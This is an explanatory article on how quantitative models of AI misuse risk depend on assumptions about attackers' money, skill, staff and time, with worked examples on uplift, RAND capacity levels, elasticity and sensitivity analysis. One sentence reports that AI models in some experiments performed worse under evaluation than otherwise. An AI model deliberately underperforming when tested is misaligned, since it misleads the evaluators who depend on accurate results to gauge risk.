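# How estimates of harm from AI misuse depend on assumptions about attackers' money, skill and team size

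## What do misuse risk models calculate, and where do attackers' resources enter?

A misuse risk model calculates how much harm people might do with the help of an AI system. Researchers build such models for attacks that are rare or have never happened, such as an engineered epidemic or a computer worm that wipes data around the world. Past cases are too few to show how large the risk is, so they break the attack into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates. Governments and AI companies can compare the result with a limit on acceptable harm, or use it to work out which safeguard would help most.

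Some of those numbers describe how many attackers there are, what they know, what they can spend and how long they will keep trying. The estimate of harm depends heavily on these numbers, but good data on any of them is scarce.

### The basic calculation

Most of the models are versions of one equation:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

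*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out this four-part form for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Traditional risk analysis has three parts: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. The paper splits the first part into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks, because AI could increase either.

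As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 criminals are able and willing to commit a certain kind of online fraud. Each tries twice a year, one attempt in a hundred works, and a success costs the victim $5 million. That makes 400 attempts, four successes and $20 million of expected annual harm.

"Expected" here means an average weighted by probability, which for rare events may not match the harm in any actual year. A report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), gives the example of an attack that has a 20% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion. Its expected annual harm is $2 billion, but the actual harm that year will be either zero or $10 billion.

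The arithmetic also changes for rare events. If one group of attackers has a 10% chance of causing a disaster this year and another has a 20% chance, adding the two would double-count the cases in which both cause one. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. GovAI's models of worms and bioterrorism also replace the fraud example's count of attempts with willingness, the chance that an attacker who could carry out an attack would choose to.

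The chance of success is usually itself a product of the chances of completing each step in the attack, because the attacker has to complete them all. If an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is 33%.

### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

To find out what an AI capability contributes, the modeller runs the calculation twice. The first run leaves out the capability and gives the baseline estimate. For the second run, the modeller changes the inputs the capability would affect, and the size of each change is the uplift. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the capability minus the expected harm at baseline.

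If AI raises the number of fraudsters from 200 to 300, their attempts from two a year to three, and their success rate from 1% to 2%, there will be 900 attempts and 18 successes a year. Expected annual harm is then $90 million, and the marginal risk is $70 million. Expected harm is four and a half times what it was, although no input more than doubled, because the model multiplies the inputs together.

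The meaning of "without AI" differs between models. In Halstead and Righetti's worm model, the baseline is a world in which AI stops improving, so attackers keep the tools they already have. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack, and in their baseline attackers get no real benefit from AI. Harm from AI tools that criminals were already using in 2025 would therefore count as baseline harm in the worm model but as marginal risk in the SaferAI models. Any comparison of the two sets of results has to account for this difference.

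AI companies mostly do not calculate marginal risk. They test what a model can do and add safeguards once its results pass a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that such tests cannot measure risk by themselves. In the fraud example, suppose a test finds that an AI system doubles a fraudster's chance of success. With the same test result, expected harm rises by $20 million a year if there are 200 fraudsters, by $2 million if there are 20, and not at all if nobody wants to commit the fraud.

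According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and models in some experiments have performed worse under evaluation than they otherwise would. The choice of score also depends on assumptions about the attacker. Evaluators often report whether a model solves a task at least once in a fixed number of tries, and a model that fails with five tries might pass with a hundred. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, asks which of those two numbers better matches the time and money that an attacker could sustain.

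### Where money, skill, staff and time come in

An attacker's resources can include money, expertise, a team, time and existing infrastructure, such as servers, a laboratory or a stock of hacking tools. An attacker may have some of these without the others. Zhang lists six resources by separating technical skill from prior knowledge of the relevant field. None of these appears by name in the equation, so the modeller has to decide which input each one changes.

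Resources can determine who counts as an attacker. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and Quantum Biology Institute, estimated the number of potential attackers for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a Second Thoughts article about why biological attacks are so rare. He started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and PhDs in industry. He assumed that one in ten knows how to perform a particular difficult laboratory step, that one lab in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would need. That left 40 to 70 people.

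The need for knowledge cuts that estimate only tenfold, while the needs for equipment and long-term access together cut it a thousandfold. By Montague's figures, an AI system that taught everyone the difficult step would raise the count only to between 400 and 700. The figures are open to dispute because the experts in the article disagreed, mainly about how hard the step is and whether the lab work would go unnoticed.

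Time and money also affect how often an attacker tries. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year with budgets of up to $10 million, but only a handful with budgets of up to $1 billion. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

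Expertise and staff most obviously affect the chance of success. One skill often helps at several steps, so a modest improvement compounds. If better training raises the chance of success at each of the five steps from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises from 33% to 59%.

Attackers' resources also affect the choice of target, which largely determines the harm from each successful attack. Hobbyist hackers generally cannot attack critical infrastructure, so in the SaferAI cyber models they carry out phishing, and only state-level attackers sabotage infrastructure. Two of the nine scenarios involve the same kind of ransomware gang, but the victim is a small company in one and a large company in the other. Murray and colleagues included both to see whether AI would help the gang attack bigger, better-defended victims.

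Modellers can account for the same shortage at more than one point in a model. If someone cannot afford the tools for an attack, a modeller could leave that person out of the count of attackers, assume fewer attempts, or assume attempts that fail. In the SaferAI cyber models, a complete failure to gather tools and information lowers the number of attempts, since the attack never starts. The researchers sometimes set the success rate for that step at 100% to avoid counting the failure twice. This is reasonable, but it means that a success rate from one model may include obstacles that are counted elsewhere in another.

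### RAND's scale of cyber operations

The GovAI worm model and the SaferAI cyber models both describe attackers using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The table shows roughly the strongest operations each level covers, following the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

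| Level | RAND's title | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Existing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure |
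| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades |

Moving up a level changes nearly all of an attacker's resources at once. Between OC2 and OC3, the team grows from one person to ten, the time available goes from weeks to months, the budget rises a hundredfold and the attacker gains major infrastructure. If a risk model gives OC3 attackers a much better chance of success, readers can't tell from the scale which of these changes made the difference. RAND acknowledges that it deliberately reduced funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure to a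 single scale, and it describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum.

The steps are uneven as well. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold again to OC5. Staff numbers stay at one for the first two levels and then rise tenfold at each level. Dividing budget by staff gives $1,000 per person at OC1, $10,000 at OC2, $100,000 at both OC3 and OC4, and $1 million at OC5. The increase in budget therefore varies from level to level, and a chart that spaces the levels evenly misleads readers about what additional spending buys.

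For attackers at the top of the scale, the budget column also leaves out most of their spending, because it covers only the specific operation. RAND notes that states build up reusable tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than starting from nothing. It cites a claim that North Korea puts 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, into cyber operations. Halstead and Righetti place North Korea among the states that can reach OC4, where an operation costs up to $10 million. A newcomer with $10 million would have far less capacity than North Korea.

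OC3 includes disgruntled employees, who may have little money or hacking skill but are already inside the organisation. RAND grouped them with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

The levels describe operations, and the same attacker can run operations at several levels. Halstead and Righetti therefore label attackers separately, from TA1 to TA5, by the highest level of operation they can carry out. China is a TA5 attacker, but it can also run cheap OC2 operations. Halstead and Righetti treat each state as a single attacker, however many hacking teams it employs. This keeps the number of TA5 attackers very small, so any figure for how often they attack has to cover the whole state.

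### Tiers by education

GovAI's bioterrorism model, described in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), instead sorts people into three tiers by training: those with a PhD in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. One advantage is that graduates are easier to count than hackers.

Righetti's wider list of possible biological attackers also comes closer to isolating expertise than the OC scale, on which skill cannot change unless money or team size changes too. The list's non-experts and highly skilled individuals both act alone or in groups of up to five, and both have between $10,000 and $1 million to spend. They still differ in more than skill, because the skilled individuals may have access to a university laboratory, while the non-experts have only a basic set-up at home.

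The education tiers don't measure how much money an attacker has or whether they have a year free for the project. Two people in the same biological tier could have budgets of $10,000 and $1 million, which are the ceilings for OC2 and OC3. That is the difference in budget between a lone professional hacker and a criminal syndicate. A "low-skilled attacker" can therefore be someone with almost no resources in a cyber model and someone with a million dollars in a biological one.

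### Where the numbers come from

When there are few records to draw on, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. Murray and colleagues recommend that experts first make their estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them, after which the researchers combine the revised figures. For every input, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. Some studies also recruit superforecasters, people who have performed well in forecasting tournaments.

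Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether expert review catches bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities, including three that they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning, and he objected to all three. The result offers some reassurance that review catches gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and does not establish that the other nine figures were right.

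Researchers can combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, favouring the values that the experts thought more likely, then multiplies them and stores the result. After many repetitions, the stored results form a distribution, which shows the middle value and the range that contains, say, 90% of the results. Multiplying all the highest values together would instead give the result for the unlikely case in which every best guess was too low.

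The simulation adds no information beyond what the experts supply, so its results omit any type of attack they overlooked. Murray and colleagues also warn that their simulations reflect doubt about average values, and so probably understate the total where a few rare attacks do far more damage than the typical one.

An estimate's sensitivity to an input is different from uncertainty about that input. Sensitivity is how far the estimate moves when the input changes by a given proportion. When a model simply multiplies its inputs, the estimate is equally sensitive to all of them, because doubling any one doubles the result. Uncertainty is how far the input's true value might be from the best guess, and it can differ enormously between inputs. The original example assumed 200 fraudsters. If the true number could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, expected annual harm could be anywhere from $2 million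 to $200 million. If instead only their success rate were uncertain, and could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the range would be $10 million to $40 million.

Murray and colleagues similarly surveyed nine cybersecurity experts for one of their scenarios. The experts' estimates of how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of how it would change the chances of success. This is partly because a probability, unlike the number of attackers, cannot exceed 100%.

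## How much does an estimate move when one assumption about attackers changes?

In the fraud example, doubling any one input doubled expected harm. Economists measure this sensitivity with elasticity, the percentage change in a result when one input changes by 1%. In a model that only multiplies its inputs together, every input has an elasticity of 1, so raising the success rate by 1% (from 1% to 1.01%, say) raises expected harm by 1%.

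Estimates can be more sensitive to assumptions about skill because skill often helps at several steps of an attack. If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, raising the chance of success at each step by 1% raises the overall chance by about 5%.

The number of steps the modeller lists affects the result. If an expert judges that AI makes each of five steps 10% more likely to succeed, the overall chance of success rises by 61%. If the modeller splits the same attack into ten steps and the expert gives the same answer for each, the overall chance rises by 159%. Murray and colleagues try to limit the number of steps, partly because experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, and the combined figure may then not describe any coherent attack.

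### Elasticity with several attacker tiers

Most models of misuse add up several attacker tiers. If H is total expected harm, Hⱼ is the part from tier j, and Nⱼ is the number of attackers in that tier, then:

H = H₁ + H₂ + …, where Hⱼ = Nⱼ × attemptsⱼ × successⱼ × harm per successⱼ

Elasticity of H to Nⱼ = (Nⱼ / H) × (∂H / ∂Nⱼ) = Hⱼ / H

The last step works because Hⱼ is proportional to Nⱼ. The result is the tier share, the fraction of total expected harm that comes from that tier. The same derivation holds for the tier's attempts, success rate and harm per success.

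Suppose amateurs account for 10% of expected harm and criminal gangs for 90%. Doubling the number of amateurs adds 10% to the total, and doubling the number of gangs adds 90%. An analyst with time to check only one of the two numbers should probably check the number of gangs, unless the number of amateurs is far more uncertain.

Elasticity describes small changes, and AI might cause large ones. If an input for one tier grows by a factor of k, total harm grows by a factor of 1 + share × (k − 1), where share is the tier's fraction of baseline harm. If amateurs start at 10%, having ten times as many of them would raise the total by 90%, and they would then account for 53% of it. A small baseline share is weak evidence that a tier will stay unimportant, because even a tier with 1% of baseline harm can nearly double the total if AI makes its members a hundred times more likely to succeed.

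### Counting all attacks or at least one

The total above counts every attack. Some models instead estimate the chance that at least one attack succeeds during the year. If n attackers each have an independent chance p of success, the two results are:

Expected number of successful attacks = n × p

Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p set at 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, they give very different answers about the value of knowing n.

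| Attackers | Expected successful attacks | Chance of at least one | Elasticity of that chance to the number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 0.0005 |

The expected number of attacks always rises in proportion to the number of attackers (an elasticity of 1). The chance of at least one attack rises almost in proportion too while attacks are rare, then flattens as it approaches certainty. Adding weak attackers then barely changes that chance, although it still raises the expected number of attacks.

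An assumption about one tier of attackers can also matter less when another tier is already likely to attack. Suppose the chance of an attack by amateurs rises from 10% to 50%. If nobody else might attack, the overall chance of an attack rises by 40 percentage points. If state hackers already have a 90% chance of attacking, it rises only from 91% to 95%. The amateurs are just as dangerous in both cases, but they affect whether any attack happens only in years when state hackers don't attack.

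The right formula depends on what happens after the first attack. Ten frauds cost about ten times as much as one, so a model of fraud should count them all. For worms, Halstead and Righetti use the formula for the chance of at least one attack, because a first major attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators, and either would change the harm from a second. Murray and colleagues calculate both the yearly chance of at least one incident and the expected harm.

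The at-least-one formula also depends heavily on the assumption that attackers succeed or fail independently. Suppose 10,000 attackers can succeed only if somebody leaks a certain tool. Each year there is a 1% chance of a leak, after which each attacker has a 1% chance of success. Each attacker's overall chance is still one in ten thousand, and the expected number of successful attacks is still one. But the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 1%, because all the successes, about 100 of them, come in the one year in 100 when the tool leaks. A modeller who knew only the average success rate could not tell the two cases apart.

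### Minimum effort and minimum budget

Using an elasticity assumes that a small change in an input causes a small change in the result. This fails when an attack requires some minimum of time or money. Suppose an attack takes at least 14 days, and 1,000 people are willing to spend 10 days on it while 50 are willing to spend 20. Only the 50 can succeed. An AI tool that cuts the time needed by 25%, to 10.5 days, adds no possible attackers, but a 30% cut, to 9.8 days, raises their number from 50 to 1,050.

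The size of such a jump depends on how many people are just short of the minimum. Because of such jumps, a trial of the first tool could correctly find no new attackers and still poorly predict the effect of the second.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes a minimum of this kind in its model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. This one concerns novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice's work counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

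Their "uplift model" estimates the marginal risk from an AI assistant. Its main inputs are:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that novices spend on an attempt
- p(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds

The expected harm is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many attempts last each length of time. Only the success curve p(t) differs between the baseline and the world with the assistant. (The printed baseline formula uses the curve for an assistant without safeguards, but the paper's definitions show that this is an error.) Further inputs account for the time a novice loses to safeguards.

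Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. 70% of attempts last one month, 25% last three months and 5% last a year. AI raises the chance of success from zero to 0.1% for one-month attempts, from 0.1% to 1% for three-month attempts and from 2% to 5% for year-long attempts. Expected annual harm rises from $25 million to $114 million, so the marginal risk is $89 million.

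The few people who persist for a year account for 80% of the harm without AI and 44% with it. The estimate with AI is also less sensitive to assumptions about persistence. If 10% of attempts lasted a year, and correspondingly fewer lasted a month, harm would be 80% higher without AI and 43% higher with it.

The model makes six assumptions. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year. Attempts are independent of one another. AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. Novices make the same requests of the assistant in the same order with or without safeguards. They aim to make a fixed number of requests each day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but argue that modellers can make all of them conservative, so that any error would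 overstate the risk.

The first, second and fourth assumptions together rule out the jump from 50 to 1,050 attackers. Under them, the two-week minimum applies even with AI, and a more capable assistant does not lead more people to try. These assumptions may be reasonable for a project that takes a novice many months, but they are much less reasonable if AI reduces the work to a few days. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests could enable serious harm. They also call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

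The $30,000 limit excludes novices who have more money and could buy more equipment, so the estimate could fall if every novice became slightly richer. The limit is reasonable for defining one tier, but an analyst studying the effect of money also has to include the next tier up. Righetti instead sets a minimum of roughly $10,000 to $100,000 that someone must have access to before counting as a potential bioterrorist.

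Righetti also counts someone as pursuing an attack only after at least about a month of effort, twice the minimum in the safety case. Changing this definition should not change the total, provided the modeller adjusts the success rate to match. Suppose 100 attempts a year last at least two weeks, and 0.5% of them succeed. If only 40 last at least a month, and nobody who gives up earlier succeeds, the success rate for those 40 is 1.25%. Both definitions give half a success a year. Combining the 100 attempts with the 1.25% success rate would give 1.25 successes a year, which is two and a half times too high.

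### When money buys staff, time and skill together

The simplest way to test a model is to change one input, note the result, and restore that input before changing the next. According to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, this one-at-a-time method is the most popular in the literature. Its appeal is that any change in the result must come from the one input that changed.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, object that changing one input at a time tests very few of the possible combinations. They picture the combinations of three uncertain inputs as points in a cube. Starting from the centre, this method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. All the tested points lie within a sphere that touches the faces and fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the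 equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

Changing one assumption about attackers' resources at a time misses some of the most likely cases, in which several resources are high at once. A gang with more money can hire more people, choose better ones and prepare for longer, so money, team size, skill and preparation time tend to be high together.

In an invented case, an analyst knows that 100 ransomware gangs are active but not how well funded they are. A poorly funded gang makes two attempts a year, succeeds in 1% of them and causes $1 million of damage per success. A well-funded gang has enough staff to make six attempts a year, enough skill to succeed in 4% of them and enough time to prepare attacks on larger victims, so each success causes $5 million of damage.

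If all the gangs are poorly funded, expected annual harm is $2 million. Raising only the number of attempts gives $6 million, raising only the success rate gives $8 million, and raising only the damage gives $10 million. If the gangs are well funded, all three inputs are high and expected harm is $120 million, so changing one input at a time greatly understates the worst case.

Changing the whole profile this way is the right way to estimate what happens if the gangs have more money, but, as with RAND's scale, it doesn't show which resource made the difference. In a model with one tier, the analyst can recover the $120 million from the separate tests by multiplying the three ratios (3 × 4 × 5 = 60). With several tiers, the analyst has to do this for each tier separately and then add up the results.

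Variance-based methods vary all the inputs at once and measure how much each contributes to the spread of results. Saltelli and colleagues describe a common measure, the first-order index, which is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned one input's true value. They use the term "sensitivity analysis" only for this kind of study of the sources of uncertainty. Elasticity is a narrower measure because it ignores how uncertain an input is.

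If each of the three inputs is equally likely to have its low or high value, independently of the others, the first-order indices are 17% for attempts, 25% for success and 31% for damage. The remaining 28% or so comes from interactions, because a higher success rate adds more harm when there are more attempts or larger victims.

If instead one unknown budget sets all three inputs, learning any one of them reveals the other two, so each index is 100% and the three add up to 300%. Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that first-order indices are hard to interpret when inputs depend on one another. They examine an alternative, Shapley effects, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another, calculates how much each reduces the variance, and averages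 over every possible order. These shares are never negative and always add up to 100%.

| Measure | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm after raising this input alone | $6 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| First-order index, independent inputs | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| Shapley effect, independent inputs | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| First-order index, one budget sets all three | 100% | 100% | 100% |
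| Shapley effect, one budget sets all three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The equal shares in the last row come from the rule for dividing credit. They don't show that staff, skill and preparation time matter equally, because an analyst can't separate the effects of inputs that always change together. To separate them, an analyst would need to find gangs with plenty of staff but little skill, or run an experiment that changes only one resource.

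Linking the three inputs also raises the estimate itself, even though the average value of each input stays the same. When the inputs are independent, expected harm averages $30 million. When one budget sets all three, expected harm is equally likely to be $2 million or $120 million, which averages $61 million. An analyst who multiplied the three averages would get $30 million, about half the correct figure in the second case. The same error arises if the analyst knows that exactly half of the 100 gangs are well funded but models all of them as average.

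A modeller can avoid this problem by making the attacker's budget or skill a separate input and letting the other inputs depend on it. Murray and colleagues do this for causes that several steps share, such as an attacker's skill. They also draw all the inputs in each simulation run from a single expert, so the judgements of an expert who is pessimistic about everything stay together.

They do not model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although they expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a similar objection to multiplying separate estimates, because the number of attacks might rise sharply if they became very profitable, while victims losing too much money would improve their defences.

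How much expected harm rises with attackers' success rate depends on how attackers and victims react. If a 1% rise in the success rate attracts 0.5% more attackers, expected harm rises by about 1.5%. If victims then respond with defences that prevent 0.7% of the harm, the net rise is about 0.8%. Harm rises by 1%, an elasticity of 1, only if nobody reacts or the reactions cancel out.

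## When do a few capable attackers outweigh many weak ones?

Weak attackers usually far outnumber strong ones, but each strong attacker is much more likely to succeed. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson weighed these differences against each other for biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). Sandberg had spoken at *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), a Future of Humanity Institute side event in Geneva, about a "risk pipeline" for predicting the most dangerous actors.

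### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

The model treats an attack as a chain of N steps from intent to a biological event, and the attacker has to pass every one. Each attacker has a "power", a single number that stands for resources in general. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-curve. It is close to zero for the weakest attackers, climbs quickly over a middle range and levels off near 100%. The model assumes the steps are independent, so the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of passing each step.

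Attackers' power follows a power law, so the number of attackers falls by a fixed factor each time power rises by a fixed factor. For example, there might be a tenth as many attackers at each tenfold increase in power.

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that a biological event would probably be caused by a highly powered attacker, even though low-powered attackers are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, low-powered attackers can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits attackers most.

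The number of steps matters so much because strong attackers' advantage in ability multiplies with each step, while weak attackers' advantage in numbers stays the same. Suppose weak attackers are 100 times as numerous as strong ones and pass each step 20% of the time, compared with 80% for the strong. In a one-step attack, the weak attackers achieve 25 times as many successes as the strong. In a five-step attack, each strong attacker is 1,024 times as likely to succeed as each weak one, so the strong achieve about ten times as many successes in total. Under these assumptions, weak attackers achieve more successes when an attack has three steps or fewer, and strong attackers achieve more when it has four or more.

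In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Michael Montague, who also made the estimate of 40 to 70 potential attackers, attributes to Sandberg and Nelson the view that biohackers and disgruntled graduate students are a small threat individually but most of the danger as a class. According to Sandberg and Nelson's abstract, however, they reach that result only for short chains, and their main conclusion is the reverse. Montague presents his paper as a challenge to theirs, but he, like them, is more worried about well-resourced attackers.

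### A simplified version

A simpler model shows where the balance tips. It is an illustration that uses different functions from Sandberg and Nelson's to keep the algebra short. Let x be an attacker's resources, and let k be the resources that give an attacker an even chance of passing each step. Then:

Attackers per unit of log resources = x^(−α)

Chance of passing one step = x / (k + x)

Expected successes per unit of log resources: R(x) = x^(−α) × [x / (k + x)]^N

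A log scale compares attackers' resources by ratio, so the range from $1,000 to $10,000 is as wide as the range from $1 million to $10 million. On that scale, x / (k + x) is an S-curve. The exponent α describes how quickly attackers become scarce as resources increase. If α is 1, a tenth as many attackers have ten times the resources, and if α is 2, a hundredth as many do.

Differentiating the logarithm of R gives the peak:

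d ln R / d ln x = N × k / (k + x) − α = 0

x* = k × (N/α − 1)

Having 1% more resources raises an attacker's overall chance of success by about N × k / (k + x) percent, but there are α percent fewer attackers at that level. For the weakest attackers, the gain in success is close to N percent. If N exceeds α, the total risk from attackers at each level rises with resources at first, then falls once success starts to level off. If N is no greater than α, the drop in attacker numbers outweighs the gain in success at every level, so the weakest attackers as a group contribute the most risk.

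With α = 1 and k = 1, the peak is at x* = 4 for a five-step attack and x* = 1 for a two-step attack. For a one-step attack the formula gives zero, so risk is concentrated among the weakest attackers. At the peak, the chance of passing each step is 1 − α/N. With five steps, this is 80% per step and 33% overall. With two steps, it is 50% per step and 25% overall. The attackers who contribute most to the risk therefore have a fair chance of success but are far from certain to succeed. Attackers with much greater resources contribute less because they are rarer and their chance of success can't rise above 100% to compensate.

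The table applies these values to an invented population of about 100,000 attackers who each try once.

| Resources, as a multiple of k | Attackers | Share of successes, 5 steps | Share of successes, 2 steps | Share of successes, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 90,000 | 0.007% | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 9,000 | 6% | 41% | 37% |
| 1 to 10 | 900 | 62% | 41% | 13% |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 28% | 8% | 2% |
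| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected successes | | 249 | 989 | 4,614 |

The 999 attackers with resources above k are 1% of the population. They account for 94% of the successes when an attack has five steps, 50% when it has two and 15% when it has one.

The number of steps also determines whether a modeller needs to know how many very weak attackers there are. Adding a row to the table for attackers with between 0.001 and 0.01 times k would bring in another 900,000 people. Expected successes would rise by about half in the one-step case. In the five-step case, they would rise by a few millionths of one success.

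### When every step gets easier

A new technology might lower k, so that attackers need fewer resources for an even chance at each step. Rewriting the model in terms of y = x/k shows the effect on the total:

Total expected successes = k^(−α) × ∫ y^(N − α − 1) / (1 + y)^N dy

The integral runs over all positive y and does not contain k, so the total scales as k^(−α). Halving the difficulty doubles the total if α is 1 and quadruples it if α is 2, because each attacker now does as well as someone with twice the resources did before, and there are 2^α times as many attackers at the lower level. The number of steps does not affect this proportion, as long as N exceeds α.

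The total therefore depends heavily on α. If every step became ten times easier, the total would rise tenfold with α = 1 but a hundredfold with α = 2. For a rough estimate of α, we can use RAND's figures for the top cyber powers, which can run 100 operations a year at up to $10 million each but only a handful of billion-dollar ones. If a handful means five, a hundredfold increase in budget cuts the number of operations twentyfold, which corresponds to an α of about 0.65. A tenfold cut in difficulty would then multiply the total by about 4.5. But these figures describe how a few governments divide their spending, and the number of private attackers could fall much faster as budgets rise.

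Lowering k also changes which attackers account for most of the risk. Since x* is proportional to k, halving the difficulty halves the resource level at which risk peaks. In the five-step example, a small cut in k raises an individual attacker's chance of success most at x = 5, but the added risk across the population peaks at x = 2 because there are more attackers with fewer resources.

Richard Moulange, an AI policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, reached a similar view about how AI helps biological attackers. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he described a study that compared novices, highly capable individuals and three levels of group. He and his colleagues judged that AI helps those in the middle most, because they can't already do everything but are competent enough to use the advice. Wiblin added that who counts as the middle depends on the task. For the hardest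 frontier science, perhaps only a state programme is close enough to succeeding for AI to make a difference, while for much simpler attacks novices might gain most.

### When stronger attackers do more harm

So far every success has counted equally. Suppose instead that the harm from a success grows as x^β. Multiplying R(x) by x^β has the same effect as replacing α with α − β:

x* = k × [N/(α − β) − 1]

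If β is 0.5, an attacker with 100 times the resources does ten times the damage. With α = 1 and k = 1, this moves the peak from x = 4 to x = 9 for five steps and from x = 1 to x = 3 for two. Even with one step, the peak is at x = 1, so the weakest attackers no longer dominate. Total harm scales as k^(−0.5), so halving the difficulty k raises it by 41% instead of 100%, because the weaker attackers who can then succeed do less damage.

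The value of β depends on the kind of attack. Fraudsters with more staff can defraud more people, so β could be substantial. An epidemic spreads by itself and might cause similar harm whoever started it, so β could be close to zero. β would be higher if better-resourced attackers could produce a more harmful pathogen.

The formula for the peak works only if α − β is between zero and N. When β equals α, every tenfold range of resources well above k contributes about the same harm, so the total depends on the highest level of resources the modeller includes. When β is greater than α, the strongest attackers in the model account for most of the harm, however few they are. Harm can't keep growing in this way, because attackers can kill only so many people and destroy only so much property.

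A smooth power law also describes the most capable attackers poorly. Continuing the table upwards would put 0.9 of an attacker between 1,000 and 10,000 times k. When there are only a few attackers of a certain kind, such as states with major weapons programmes, a modeller does better to list them and estimate each one's capability and intentions separately.

### One step much harder than the rest

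Montague argues that an engineered organism can cause a global catastrophe only if it is new to the defenders and able to spread over large areas. Whether it spreads depends mostly on the environment, which is far more complex than the organism, so the developer can't predict this from the design and has to test it. Testing is slow and expensive, and the developer has to repeat it after each change. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only well-resourced attackers who mean to do harm could succeed.

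In the simplified model, if one of the five steps requires 10,000 times the resources of the others for an even chance of success, expected successes in the invented population fall from 249 to 0.5. The nine strongest attackers account for 44% of those remaining successes, the next 90 for 40%, the next 900 for 16%, and the 99,000 below them for about 0.5%. The hard step shifts the risk towards the strongest attackers, as Montague expects, although the group of 900 still matters.

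If the number of attackers falls faster as resources rise, the shift almost disappears. With α = 2, the hard step moves the peak only from x = 1.5 to x = 3, still thousands of times below the resources needed for an even chance at that step. An attacker with a tenth of the resources has roughly a tenth of the chance of passing it, but there are a hundred times as many of them. One very hard step greatly reduces the total risk, but capable attackers do not necessarily account for most of the risk that remains.

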